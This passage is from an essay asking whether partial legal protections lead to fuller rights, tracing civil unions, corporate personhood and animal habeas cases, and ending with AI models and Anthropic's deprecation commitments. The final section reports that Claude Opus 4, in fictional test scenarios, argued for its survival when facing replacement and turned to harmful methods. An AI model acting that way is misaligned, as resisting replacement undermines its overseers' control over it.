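The scholars William Eskridge and Yuval Merin drew on this history to argue that campaigners in the United States should accept civil unions as a necessary stage on the way to marriage. Aloni (2010), in *Incrementalism, Civil Unions, and the Possibility of Predicting Legal Recognition of Same-Sex Marriage*, replied that the theory could not predict which country or state would come next, and that civil unions could delay marriage. Once couples have nearly all the rights of marriage, the public may regard the remaining complaint as a dispute over the word "marriage". Couples also have less money at stake, and some activists never wanted marriage.

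Denmark was Aloni's best example. In 2007, eighteen years after Denmark introduced the first registered partnerships, its family minister told parliament that the law did not discriminate, because registered couples had all the rights of married couples except a church wedding. Aloni saw no sign of change there, and he thought same-sex marriage was unlikely to come soon in Britain or Ireland.

Denmark opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2012, Parliament did so for England and Wales in 2013, and Irish voters approved it in 2015. *Incrementalism Revisited* (Hamilton and Sperti, 2023) adds that his doubts also proved wrong in France, Germany and Switzerland. His wider claim that nobody can predict which country will be next has held up better, partly because his own forecasts were no more accurate than the ones he criticised.

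The claim about delay is harder to judge, because it depends on when these countries would have opened marriage without partnerships. Spain legalized same-sex marriage in 2005 and Portugal in 2010, and neither had a national partnership law first, so Merin was wrong to call that stage necessary. Germany introduced partnerships in 2001 but didn't legalize same-sex marriage until 2017. Partnerships may have contributed to that delay, but Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats, who led the government from 2005, opposed same-sex marriage and might have blocked it for just as long without partnerships.

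### Twenty-nine countries

As of 2026, 29 European countries have created a national registered partnership for same-sex couples, and 20 of them have since legalized same-sex marriage. The table counts from the year each law took effect.

| Years from partnership to marriage | Countries |
|---|---|
| 3–4 | Belgium, Ireland, Malta, Netherlands |
| 8–11 | Andorra, Austria, Estonia, Greece, Luxembourg, United Kingdom (England and Wales) |
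| 14–16 | Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Slovenia, Sweden, Switzerland |
| 23 | Denmark |
| No marriage yet (year partnership began) | Czech Republic (2006), Hungary (2009), Croatia (2014), Cyprus (2015), Italy (2016), San Marino (2019), Monaco (2020), Montenegro (2021), Latvia (2024) |

The count leaves out Lithuania, where courts began to register partnerships case by case in 2025.

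All 11 countries that introduced civil partnerships before 2006 now have same-sex marriage, compared with half of the 18 that introduced them later. Some of the other nine may need more time. Every country that moved from partnerships to marriage did so within 16 years, except Denmark, and only two of the nine, the Czech Republic and Hungary, have had partnerships for longer than that.

Other countries may never move beyond civil partnerships. The constitutions of Hungary, Croatia, Montenegro and Latvia define marriage as the union of a man and a woman. Croatian voters added that definition in December 2013, and parliament created partnerships the following summer as a substitute for the same-sex marriages that voters had just ruled out.

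Spain and Portugal are the only European countries to have opened marriage to same-sex couples without ever having a national partnership law. This pattern is weaker evidence that partnerships lead to marriage than it looks, because tolerant countries were likely to adopt both. Countries also copied one another, so the 29 cases are not independent. *Same-Sex Marriage and the Role of Transnational Law* (2016) describes a "ripple effect" between countries, which European courts can strengthen, and rejects theories that treat legal change as determined in advance.

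The United Kingdom is a better comparison because the same partnership law took effect throughout the country in December 2005. Same-sex couples could marry in England, Wales and Scotland from 2014, but not in Northern Ireland until 2020. Hamilton and Sperti recount that a narrow majority of the Northern Ireland Assembly voted for marriage in November 2015. The Democratic Unionist Party blocked it with a veto meant to protect the region's two communities from each other. The Assembly later stopped sitting because its parties could not agree to share power, and the British Parliament changed the law in its absence. Ten years of partnerships may have helped produce that majority, but they did not overcome the veto.

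Italy created civil unions only under pressure from courts. In 2010 its Constitutional Court held that the constitution reserved marriage for a man and a woman, but that same-sex couples had a right to some legal recognition. Parliament did nothing until the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Italy in 2015. The civil unions that Parliament created in 2016 left out adoption. Hamilton and Sperti found that debate then moved to parenting and hate speech, although 59% of Italians supported same-sex marriage in a 2020 poll. This is the kind of stall that Aloni warned about. But the 2010 ruling may have contributed more to it than the civil unions did, because the ruling probably means that same-sex marriage requires a constitutional amendment.

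Legislators can also use partnerships to withdraw the right to marry. A court opened marriage to same-sex couples in Bermuda, a British territory, in 2017. The next year the legislature replaced same-sex marriage with domestic partnerships for new couples, and in 2022 the Privy Council in London upheld the change.

### When only the name is left

In the United States, civil unions weakened states' legal defense for excluding same-sex couples from marriage. A state that treats two groups differently must give a reason, and states that limited marriage to a man and a woman usually argued that marriage encourages couples who might conceive by accident to stay together, and that children do best with a mother and a father. A state could use these reasons to defend denying same-sex couples adoption or financial support. But once it had granted them every right of marriage except the name, the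 reasons no longer helped, because withholding the name did not affect who had children or who raised them.

Connecticut's legislature created civil unions in 2005 without a court order, and defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman in the same law. Eight same-sex couples had already sued for the right to marry. A trial judge ruled against them, reasoning that civil unions now gave them the same rights as marriage and that they had therefore suffered no legal harm. In *Kerrigan v. Commissioner of Public Health* (2008), the state's supreme court reversed that decision by four to three. The state had declined to argue that excluding same-sex couples from marriage was good for children. Its only remaining reasons were preserving tradition and keeping its law consistent with other states' laws, and the majority found neither sufficient.

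Connecticut had also tried to limit an earlier grant of rights by stating in its 1991 anti-discrimination law that the legislature did not condone homosexuality and was not authorising same-sex marriage. In *Kerrigan* the majority treated the first statement as evidence that the state officially disfavoured gay people, which helped to justify reviewing the marriage law more strictly. Justice Blackmun's assurance that non-citizens would not gain the vote had worked better, perhaps because he gave a reason, while Connecticut's disclaimer mostly expressed disapproval.

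By 2005, California had given registered couples almost all the rights of marriage. Its supreme court legalized same-sex marriage in May 2008, but voters banned it that November by passing Proposition 8. In *Perry v. Brown* (2012), a federal appeals court struck down the measure by two to one, without deciding whether every state had to allow same-sex marriage. The court did not accept that the purpose of Proposition 8 was to protect children, because the measure had not changed same-sex couples' rights as parents.

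Proposition 8's defenders objected that this turned the Constitution into a "one-way ratchet". Judge Stephen Reinhardt answered that a state may withdraw a right it never had to grant, but needs a legitimate reason to withdraw it from only one group. The ruling ceased to be precedent when the Supreme Court vacated it in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), because the private campaigners defending the measure had no standing to appeal. Same-sex marriages then resumed in California under the trial judge's order.

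In its *Hollingsworth* brief, the federal government turned the argument about names into a general rule. It asked the Court to focus on California and pointed out that seven other states also gave same-sex couples all or nearly all the rights of marriage but not the name: Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Nevada, New Jersey, Oregon and Rhode Island. It left open whether a state that had granted fewer rights could keep refusing them marriage.

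At the hearing, Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that a state that does nothing for gay couples hurts them more than one that does something. The government's lawyer, Donald Verrilli, replied that a state might still have valid arguments if its own laws had not undercut them. Under such a rule, a legislator who favours civil unions but opposes marriage has a reason to vote against both. Or the legislator could vote for civil unions that leave out adoption, so that the state keeps a reason to treat gay couples differently.

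It is hard to tell how many legislators thought this way. By 2013 about 20 states had amended their constitutions to rule out civil unions or similar arrangements as well as marriage. Most had done so years before the brief, and many voters disapproved of gay relationships under any name. If states refused civil unions to avoid marriage, the refusal gained them little time. All eight states in the government's group had same-sex marriage by October 2014, four through their legislatures and four through courts. The states that had granted nothing had to allow it by June 2015.

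Civil unions were not a necessary stage in America either. Massachusetts never had them. After its highest court ruled for same-sex marriage in 2003, state senators asked whether civil unions would be enough, and the judges said no.

Judges in Europe have disagreed about whether giving same-sex couples nearly equal rights strengthens their claim to marriage. Austria's Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that partnership and marriage had become so similar that keeping them separate was discriminatory. But in 2006 an English judge refused to recognise the Canadian marriage of Susan Wilkinson and Celia Kitzinger, partly because Parliament had given same-sex couples the substance of marriage while deliberately withholding its name.

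### From *Lawrence* to *Obergefell*

The Supreme Court had also tried to limit its own reasoning. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), it struck down a law that made sex between two men or two women a crime. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the case did not involve whether the government must formally recognise gay relationships. "Do not believe it", Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent. If moral disapproval could not justify the Texas law, he asked, what could justify keeping gay couples from marrying? He argued that encouraging childbirth could not, because states let the sterile and the elderly marry.

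Not all judges accepted the argument that *Lawrence* had removed the reasons for excluding same-sex couples from marriage. The Massachusetts court cited *Lawrence* when it ruled for same-sex marriage five months later, but the highest courts of New York, Washington and Maryland upheld their states' marriage laws in 2006 and 2007.

A decade later, in *United States v. Windsor* (2013), the Supreme Court required the federal government to recognise same-sex marriages that states allowed, and again said that its ruling went no further. Scalia again predicted that courts would extend it. That December a federal judge agreed with his reading of *Windsor* and struck down Utah's ban. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the Court ruled five to four that every state must let same-sex couples marry. Kennedy acknowledged the progress since *Lawrence*, writing that "outlaw to outcast may be a step forward",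 but said it fell short of full liberty.

Scalia correctly predicted that the Court would recognize a right to same-sex marriage, but it is less clear that logic was the reason. No American state allowed same-sex marriage when he wrote his dissent in *Lawrence*, and 37 did just before *Obergefell*. In Gallup's polls, support rose from 42% in 2004 to 60% in 2015. Non-citizens who sued for the vote in the 1970s also argued from consistency, but public opinion had not shifted comparably in their favor.

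### Did the laws change people's minds?

Partnerships could have led to marriage by making the public more accepting, as Eskridge expected. Tarik Abou-Chadi and Ryan Finnigan tested this in *Rights for Same-Sex Couples and Public Attitudes Toward Gays and Lesbians in Europe*, published in 2019. They used a survey repeated across Europe every two years since 2002 to compare changes in attitudes in countries that had changed their laws with changes elsewhere. Attitudes improved after countries opened marriage to same-sex couples, but did not improve in the same way after countries created lesser partnerships.

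If that is right, partnerships probably did not prepare the public for same-sex marriage, and any help they gave came through courts and parliaments. The study's design cannot rule out that countries legalized same-sex marriage just when attitudes were about to improve anyway.

In a study published in 2017, Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed 1,063 Americans five times before and after the *Obergefell* ruling. Afterwards, people thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own opinions had not changed. In a separate experiment, leading some participants to expect a favourable ruling shifted their personal attitudes as well. A ruling may therefore change behaviour before it changes opinions, because people who feel outnumbered tend to keep quiet.

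In 2019 Eugene Ofosu and three colleagues reported a larger effect, based on about a million responses to online tests of bias against gay people, collected over 12 years. Bias was already falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, and it fell roughly twice as fast afterwards. But in the 15 states that had never legalised it on their own, bias rose after *Obergefell* imposed it. The participants were volunteers, so they may not represent the public, but the difference between the two groups of states suggests that people respond to who changed the law as well as to the change.

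### Which further steps came true

People who warned that early gay rights laws would lead to same-sex marriage were often ridiculed. *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* (Volokh, 2005) collects examples. In 1994 a Louisville newspaper called it "arrant nonsense" that a hate crimes law would lead to gay marriage. In 1989 the *Boston Globe* assured readers that a ban on discrimination would not put Massachusetts on a slippery slope towards gay marriage. The Massachusetts court that ruled for same-sex marriage in 2003 cited that ban as evidence that the state no longer treated homosexuality as immoral. Vermont's supreme court had relied on similar laws in 1999, when it ordered the state to give same-sex couples the benefits of marriage.

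These courts used the earlier laws as reasons, which is better evidence than the order of events alone. But Volokh acknowledges that changing attitudes to sex may have caused both the early laws and the later ones. He also gives an example of a warning that proved wrong. In 1872 Tennessee's supreme court refused to recognise an interracial marriage from another state, arguing that it would then have to accept incest and harems. Interracial marriage has been legal in every state since 1967, and the states have not had to accept either.

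Many opponents predicted that same-sex marriage would lead to legal polygamy. He accepted that it would strengthen the argument for polygamy, because tradition would be a weaker reason to exclude three people once it was not a good enough reason to exclude two men. But he expected the chance of legalization to rise only "from minuscule to merely very small". Gay Americans numbered in the millions and had friends and relatives throughout the country, while most polygamists lived in isolated religious communities. Both feminists and religious conservatives would object to polygamy.

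He thought broader laws against private discrimination were much more likely, because the same movement wanted them, winning on marriage would make that movement look powerful to legislators, and most Americans already supported such laws. About a tenth of the public was open to same-sex marriage but opposed these laws, and he thought those people had a real reason to worry.

Both forecasts have held up so far. No state recognises polygamous marriage, although Chief Justice John Roberts argued in his *Obergefell* dissent that much of the majority's reasoning would apply to it. Since 2020, a few towns in Massachusetts have let groups of more than two people register as domestic partners. Also in 2020, the Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that employers may not dismiss people for being gay. It based that protection on the word "sex" in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, not on the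 right to marry. In 2023 the Court limited such protections when it ruled that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples.

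## How far the argument has carried corporations and animals

The web designer in the 2023 case sued together with her company, 303 Creative LLC, and the Court's majority wrote that people do not lose their freedom of speech by speaking through a company. American corporations now have most of the constitutional rights that individuals have. Women, Black Americans and same-sex couples had all argued that they were the equals of people who already held the right they wanted, but nobody thinks a railway company is the equal of a human being. That corporations still gained rights beyond property and contract suggests that partial rights can lead to fuller ones even for claimants whom others do not recognise as equals.

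Unlike companies, animals can suffer, and British law has protected some of them from cruelty for two centuries. Yet they have gained almost none of the rights that companies have. Ehrett (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that lawyers could use either history as a model for AI personhood.

### A bank's right to sue

In the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone described three core rights of any corporation: to own property, to make contracts, and to sue and be sued, all in its own name. In *We the Corporations*, Winkler (2018) traces how American companies went from these private-law rights to constitutional ones.

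The first case began in 1805, when Georgia taxed the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States, a mostly private company that Congress had chartered. The Bank refused to pay, and a tax collector named Peter Deveaux carried off two boxes of its silver. The Bank expected to lose in Georgia's own courts, so it sued in federal court, which the Constitution allows for disputes "between Citizens of different States". Its lawyer, Horace Binney, argued that the Bank's members were citizens and the real parties to the case. He did not claim that the Bank itself was a citizen. Deveaux's lawyer replied that a corporation is a legal person separate from its members, so their citizenship was irrelevant.

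In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that a corporation was "certainly not a citizen", but he let the Bank sue on the basis of its members' citizenship. Two years later, Congress closed the Bank by refusing to renew its charter, by a single vote, but other companies could still sue on the same basis.

Winkler finds the same division over the next two centuries. Companies usually gained rights when judges focused on the people in them rather than on the company itself. Opponents of corporate power stressed that a corporation was a separate, artificial person, because such a person might need only the rights that suit a business. On Winkler's account, legal personhood did more to keep corporate rights partial than to expand them.

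### From charters to searches

In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire's legislature could not take control of the college by rewriting its 1769 royal charter, because the Constitution bans state laws that impair contracts. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a corporation is an artificial being with only the powers its charter gives it. But he relied mainly on the donors, who had given money on the charter's terms and whose wishes the trustees now represented. Justice Joseph Story added that a state could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it. States soon did this routinely, which limited what later companies could gain from the ruling.

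The next large step came from the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects every "person". In 1882 Roscoe Conkling, a former senator who had helped draft it, told the Supreme Court that the drafters had replaced the word "citizens" with "person" to include corporations. He was representing the Southern Pacific Railroad and produced an unpublished journal of the drafting committee to support his story. Winkler shows that the story was untrue.

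That case ended without a ruling. In a later one, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced before the hearing that the justices did not want to hear argument about whether the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause applied to corporations, because they all thought it did. They then decided the case on a narrow point about who could tax the railway's fences. Waite gave no reason for the justices' view, and his announcement appears only in the court reporter's summary, which is not part of the ruling. Two years later, in a case about a mining company, the Court explained that corporations are associations of individuals, and it treated the question as settled from then on. According to a count that Winkler cites, the Court decided 312 cases about corporations' rights under the amendment between 1868 and 1912, and 28 about the rights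 of Black Americans.

In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court denied corporations one right and granted them another, relying on a different idea of the corporation for each. A grand jury investigating the tobacco industry had ordered Edwin Hale, a company officer, to hand over a large number of his firm's contracts and letters. The Court held that a company cannot refuse because its papers would incriminate it, since the state creates corporations and may inspect their books to see whether they have abused their powers. But the Court also held that the order was so broad that it was an unreasonable search. It reasoned that a corporation is an association of individuals, who do not give up this protection by forming one. Companies still have no right against self-incrimination.

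### Speech, elections and religion

In the early twentieth century the US Supreme Court held that corporations had property rights but not personal liberty rights such as free speech. Liberal justices later extended some liberty rights to corporations, often in cases with sympathetic claimants. Some of these were newspaper companies, and freedom of the press would have meant little if it had not covered them. Another was the NAACP, also a corporation, which in 1958 won the right to withhold its membership list from Alabama officials. The Court let the organisation assert its members' right to privacy because they would have had to identify themselves to claim it in person.

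*First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) used a different rationale. Massachusetts had made it a crime for companies to spend money on most referendums, and several banks and businesses wanted to oppose a proposed income tax. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for a five-justice majority, asked whether the law suppressed speech that the First Amendment protects, not whether corporations have the same free-speech rights as people. He reasoned that speech about a referendum informs voters whoever pays for it. Under this reasoning, the speaker need not have the same rights as a person, or even have members. Justice William Rehnquist replied that states give companies perpetual life and limited liability to help them do business, and that these advantages could be dangerous in politics.

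The Court combined the two rationales in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010). A nonprofit group wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries, when federal law restricted corporate spending on such films. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a majority of five that the value of political speech does not depend on who is speaking, and that Congress may not punish "associations of citizens" for it. Justice John Paul Stevens responded with his own argument from consistency. He wrote that voting also expresses a political opinion, so the majority's reasoning might make it unconstitutional to deny corporations the vote.

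The New Republic's *The 200-Year Legal Struggle That Led to Citizens United* reports Winkler's view that the decision was the logical result of two centuries of case law. But in 1990 the Court had used many of the same precedents to uphold a Michigan ban on corporate election spending. When the Court decided *Citizens United* in 2010, Samuel Alito had replaced Sandra Day O'Connor, who had voted to uphold similar federal limits in 2003. The precedents made the ruling possible, but different justices could have cited them and ruled the other way.

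In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), a family-owned chain of craft shops objected on religious grounds to paying for some kinds of contraception in its employees' health insurance. A 1993 statute protects a "person's" exercise of religion, and federal law normally counts corporations as persons. The Court relied on that definition, so the company's legal personhood helped it win. But Justice Alito wrote for the majority that corporations are given rights to protect the people who own and run them, and the ruling covered only companies with few owners. Because the ruling interpreted a statute, Congress could reverse it.

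Corporations won these rights without a mass movement demanding them, and by 2016 sixteen states had backed a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*. This is good evidence that rights can expand without public sympathy for their holders, but it fits almost as well with the view that power decides who gets rights. Winkler points out that large companies can afford the best lawyers and treat lawsuits as a cost of business, and that even a failed suit may discourage legislators from passing new rules.

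### Why companies do not vote

American corporations do not vote in national or state elections, and hardly anyone proposes that they should. They won most of their other rights on the grounds that these rights protect the people behind the company, which helps explain why they have no vote. A corporate vote would give those people a second one. Duplication alone does not rule out a right, since the Court protected corporate speech even though shareholders can speak for themselves. But extra speech is easier to reconcile with democracy than extra votes, because people accept that some citizens speak more than others, but not that some should vote twice.

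The City of London, the old financial district, is an exception. Businesses there can name voters for the City's council, roughly in proportion to their workforce. A firm with 10 workers can name two, and a firm with 50 can name ten. Only about 8,600 people live in the City, while several hundred thousand work there. Parliament abolished the business vote in the rest of the country's local elections in 1969, but in 2002 it extended the City's version, which had covered sole traders and partners, to companies and other organisations. Even in the City, the people a firm names vote as individuals, and the firm may not tell them how. Melbourne also lets companies appoint up to two voters each for city elections. Neither arrangement has led to a corporate vote for a national parliament.

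### Two centuries of cruelty laws

In 1822 Parliament made it an offence to beat or ill-treat horses, sheep and cattle "wantonly and cruelly". It extended protection to dogs and banned bull-baiting in 1835, began to regulate experiments on animals in 1876, and in 2006 required owners to meet their animals' needs. A 2022 act recognised vertebrates, octopuses and crabs as sentient and set up a committee to advise ministers on how their policies affect these animals. *Does Sentience Legislation Help Animals* found that laws recognising sentience usually bring little immediate change.

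Protections therefore did lead to further protections, but not to private-law rights. The rationale for cruelty laws helps to explain why. English judges came to define cruelty as causing *unnecessary* suffering. In *Ford v. Wiley* (1889) they ruled against a farmer who had sawn the horns off his cattle, because the pain was out of proportion to any benefit. Under this test, people may use animals for legitimate purposes, and the only question is whether they could do so less painfully. Someone can use it to demand less painful methods of slaughter, but needs a different principle to object to slaughter itself.

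### Chimpanzees and elephants in court

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, looked for a different principle in habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court orders a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. It suited the project because judges had largely developed it themselves and because anyone can usually apply on a prisoner's behalf. From 2013 the project asked New York courts to move chimpanzees to sanctuaries, arguing that chimpanzees have a right to bodily liberty because they are autonomous, meaning that they make choices and direct their own lives.

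In 2014 a New York appeals court rejected the claim for Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owner, Patrick Lavery, kept him in a cage. The judges reasoned that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Babies cannot bear them either, but in a second *Lavery* case, in 2017, another appeals court answered that babies and people in comas still belong to the human community. When New York's highest court declined to hear a further appeal in 2018, Judge Eugene Fahey agreed on procedural grounds but criticised the lower courts' reasoning. He wrote that a chimpanzee is not a person in the ordinary sense but is not merely a thing.

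The project's best-known client was Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. In *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled five to two against her. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote that habeas corpus protects human beings "because they are humans", so an elephant's intelligence made no difference. She added that the project wanted to transfer Happy rather than free her, which implied that Happy had no right to liberty. She did not consider companies a precedent, because humans act through them and companies bear legal duties.

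DiFiore also treated animals' existing protections as a reason not to give them more. New York bans cruelty to animals, restricts the ivory trade, forbids most elephant acts and allows trusts for the care of pets. She took these laws to show that legislators accepted the distinction between humans and animals, and thought a right to liberty would displace the system they had designed. Lady Sandhurst lost her council seat because of similar reasoning.

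Her other main concern was that recognizing a right to liberty for elephants would raise the same question about dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs and chickens. She expected a flood of petitions and a threat to farming, medical research and pet ownership. Judge Rowan Wilson replied in dissent that a ruling for Happy would not free any other animal, or even guarantee that Happy would move. The argument that one right leads to another may inspire advocates, but it also gives a judge who fears the later rights a reason to refuse the first.

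The dissenters relied on the history of habeas corpus. In 1772 Lord Mansfield used it to free James Somerset, an enslaved man held on a ship bound for Jamaica. In 1860 New York's own Court of Appeals upheld the release of eight people whom Juliet Lemmon had brought from Virginia as slaves. English judges used it to release a wife whose husband had locked her in a hayloft. They also used it to transfer children between guardians, which undercut DiFiore's point about transfers. Wilson and Judge Jenny Rivera argued that all these people had gone to court while the law treated them as property or as under someone else's control. DiFiore called the comparison "odious". The dissenters answered that they were not equating slaves or wives with elephants, only showing that judges had not required full legal status before hearing a claim.

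Their examples support that narrow point better than they support a right for Happy. By Wilson's own account, Mansfield ruled only that the slaveholder's stated reason for holding Somerset was insufficient, and a New York statute had already freed slaves whose owners brought them into the state. In another of his cases, a wife won because her husband had signed a separation agreement. The judges in these cases had some existing law to rely on, and Happy's lawyers had much less. The prisoners were also human, which the majority thought decisive. Rivera called its reasoning circular, but DiFiore did argue that the line belongs there because humans as a species can take on legal duties and animals cannot. Wilson objected that the law also gives rights to young children and profoundly disabled adults, who cannot take on duties either, and that merely belonging to the human species does not explain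 why.

In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court without dissent rejected a habeas claim on behalf of five elephants. Colorado's habeas statute covers "any person", and the state's general definition of that word includes corporations, trusts and any "other legal entity". A similar definition had helped Hobby Lobby win its exemption. The Colorado court concluded that the legislature had meant human beings, and would have said plainly if it wanted to make the "monumental change" of including animals. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) asked for a rehearing, arguing that judges should not have let the legislature limit such an old safeguard of liberty.

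Every habeas petition the project had brought in the United States had failed by then. A New York judge came closest to granting one in 2015, when she signed an order headed "writ of habeas corpus" for two chimpanzees, but she crossed out those words the next day. Courts elsewhere have gone further. An Argentine judge granted a petition for a chimpanzee named Cecilia in 2016 and sent her to a sanctuary in Brazil. A Colombian court granted one for a bear in 2017, but the country's Constitutional Court rejected the claim in 2020.

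The project has made some progress in the United States. Fahey, Wilson and Rivera all sat on New York's highest court, and Wilson has since become chief judge, according to *Five Highlights of the Happy the Elephant Dissents* on the Nonhuman Rights Project's site. But the lawsuits have also provoked legislators. Idaho and Utah now forbid personhood for animals while still treating corporations as persons, as Liebman (2026) describes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*.

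### Momentum or complacency

Animal advocates disagree about whether better cages bring people closer to ending animal farming. Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University, thinks they move people further from it. He argues that reforms make people complacent by reassuring them that farmers treat animals well, and reinforce the idea that animals are property whose interests matter only when protecting them is cheap. Reformers reply that each victory builds momentum that makes the next one easier.

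Francione's worry that reforms make people complacent is plausible, because something similar may have happened in criminal law. Some scholars have argued that detailed rules for death sentences made American jurors more willing to impose them, by easing the jurors' sense of responsibility. In a 2017 survey, 75% of American adults said the animal products they bought usually came from humanely treated animals, although factory farms produce most American meat and eggs. People are evidently complacent, but the survey does not show whether reforms are the reason.

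In *Momentum vs. complacency from welfare reforms*, Anthis (2017) collected evidence on both sides for the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how moral concern spreads. The institute's founders favour welfare reforms. It also surveyed researchers in the field, who leaned strongly towards momentum too, but many of them work for or with the organisations that campaign for reform.

The direct evidence is thin. *The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms* (2022) reviews several studies whose results point towards momentum:

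- Jayson Lusk examined supermarket sales in San Francisco and Oakland around California's 2008 vote on Proposition 2, which restricted cages for hens. News coverage of the measure seems to have increased demand for cage-free and organic eggs and reduced demand for others.
- Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk found that Americans ate less meat when the media paid more attention to farm animals' welfare, in data from 1982 to 2008.
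- In an experiment by Krystal Caldwell, people who read about welfare reforms were more likely to say they would eat fewer animal products than people who read unrelated articles.
- Romain Espinosa and Nicolas Treich found that messages calling for better treatment and messages calling for abolition both weakened people's justifications for eating meat.

Francione could accept most of this. Shoppers who switch to cage-free eggs are still buying eggs, perhaps with less guilt. Coverage of animal welfare includes exposés of cruelty as well as news of reforms, and people's stated intentions about what they will eat are a poor guide to their actual diets.

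The 2022 experiment tested the disagreement more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 1,520 Americans to read an article about companies' promises to buy only cage-free eggs, about hens in battery cages, or about traffic jams. Participants then answered questions on a seven-point scale about their support for bans on factory farming, slaughterhouses and animal farming, and about related attitudes. Those who read about the cage-free promises scored 0.14 points higher than those who read about traffic, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those who read about battery cages scored 0.23 points higher than the traffic group, which was statistically significant.

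The study did not find the predicted momentum, but it is also evidence against strong complacency. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the reform article ran from a fall of 0.07 points to a rise of 0.35, which leaves little room for a large fall. Further analysis suggested that the article made readers slightly more hopeful about change and more inclined to think that other people cared about farm animals. There was no sign that it reduced opposition to farming by convincing readers that animals were well treated. But reading one article for a few minutes is very different from seeing reassuring labels on eggs for years.

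Ten years after passing Proposition 2, California voters passed Proposition 12, which set stricter standards for hens, pigs and calves and applied them to products from other states. About 63% voted yes both times, so the first reform does not seem to have made voters either keener or more complacent. But in November 2024, about 85% of voters in California's Sonoma County rejected a ban on large factory farms. California's reforms have led to stricter reforms, but not yet to support for much more radical change.

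Reforms can also be reversed. *The Individual and the Bathwater* warns that companies may abandon their promises if customers will not pay for them, and that politicians have little reason to act if voters do not notice. In February 2025, Nevada suspended its cage-free egg rule for 120 days after bird flu pushed up prices.

### Three advantages that companies had

Companies had the right to sue from the start. Blackstone's list included it, and *Deveaux* extended it to the federal courts. Companies could therefore bring hundreds of constitutional cases and lose many of them without losing the right to sue. The Nonhuman Rights Project has been trying to win the same right for animals. The Colorado elephants lost because they had no standing, so no court had to decide whether their captivity was unjust.

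Corporations also had owners who gained from each new right. Many of the people with a financial interest in animals would lose if animals gained rights, and the New York Farm Bureau and groups representing zoos and medical researchers filed briefs in Happy's case. Profit cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Dartmouth College, the NAACP and Citizens United won some of the most important rulings for corporations and were not businesses. Like the Southern Pacific Railroad, each had a group of people behind it whose own rights a court could protect by protecting the organisation.

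This also helps explain why the original rationale carried companies so much further. The law lets companies own property and make contracts so that people can act together, and a heavy tax or a sweeping search can interfere with that purpose as much as a theft can. Judges could therefore extend one right after another to companies without deciding that a company mattered in itself. But the corporate cases do not show that claimants can win rights without appealing to human equality, because the judges usually relied on the equality of the companies' members. *Bellotti* is the main exception, since it relied on the value of the speech to its listeners.

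An elephant, unlike a corporation, has no members whose rights a court could extend to her. Her advocates have to persuade judges that she matters for her own sake, and more than cruelty laws have ever required. The New York laws that come closest to giving animals private-law rights allow trusts for pets and let a divorce court consider a pet's interests when deciding who keeps it. Both apply to animals that people already want to look after.

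## Would partial protections for AI systems lead to fuller claims?

No country gives AI systems enforceable legal rights. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but this was a publicity stunt. The law treats AI systems as property, and their owners may copy, alter or delete them. The only protections are ones that companies have adopted voluntarily.

### What Anthropic has promised its models

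In August 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, let two of them end conversations with persistently abusive users. That November, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model (the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run) for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model it retires and record any preferences about future models, but did not promise to act on them.

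Some of Anthropic's reasons had nothing to do with the models' welfare. Researchers can learn from old models, and some users are attached to them. Another reason was safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 had argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and had turned to harmful methods when the scenario left it no ethical ones. Anthropic hoped models would behave better if retirement gave them less to object to. Its most speculative reason, it said, was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

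Before making these promises, Anthropic held a trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more help to users who valued particular models. In response, Anthropic developed a standard procedure and published a support page. It later went further with Claude Opus 3, which in January 2026 became the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Opus 3 asked for somewhere to publish its reflections. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company gave it a weekly newsletter for at least three months and kept it available to paying subscribers.

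Outsiders also wanted more. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed "excellent first steps" and asked for practical ways to keep some access to old models. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the essay suggested restarting old models from time to time, arguing that this would do more to satisfy any wish they had to survive.

This is only weak evidence of escalation. Anthropic had already said in November 2025 that it was exploring ways to keep some retired models available, so the same concerns probably led to both the first promises and the later ones. The additions were also fairly cheap. Serving models to the public costs more with each model the company keeps running, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a guide for developers, describes making past models public again only as a hope.

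### The case against AI rights

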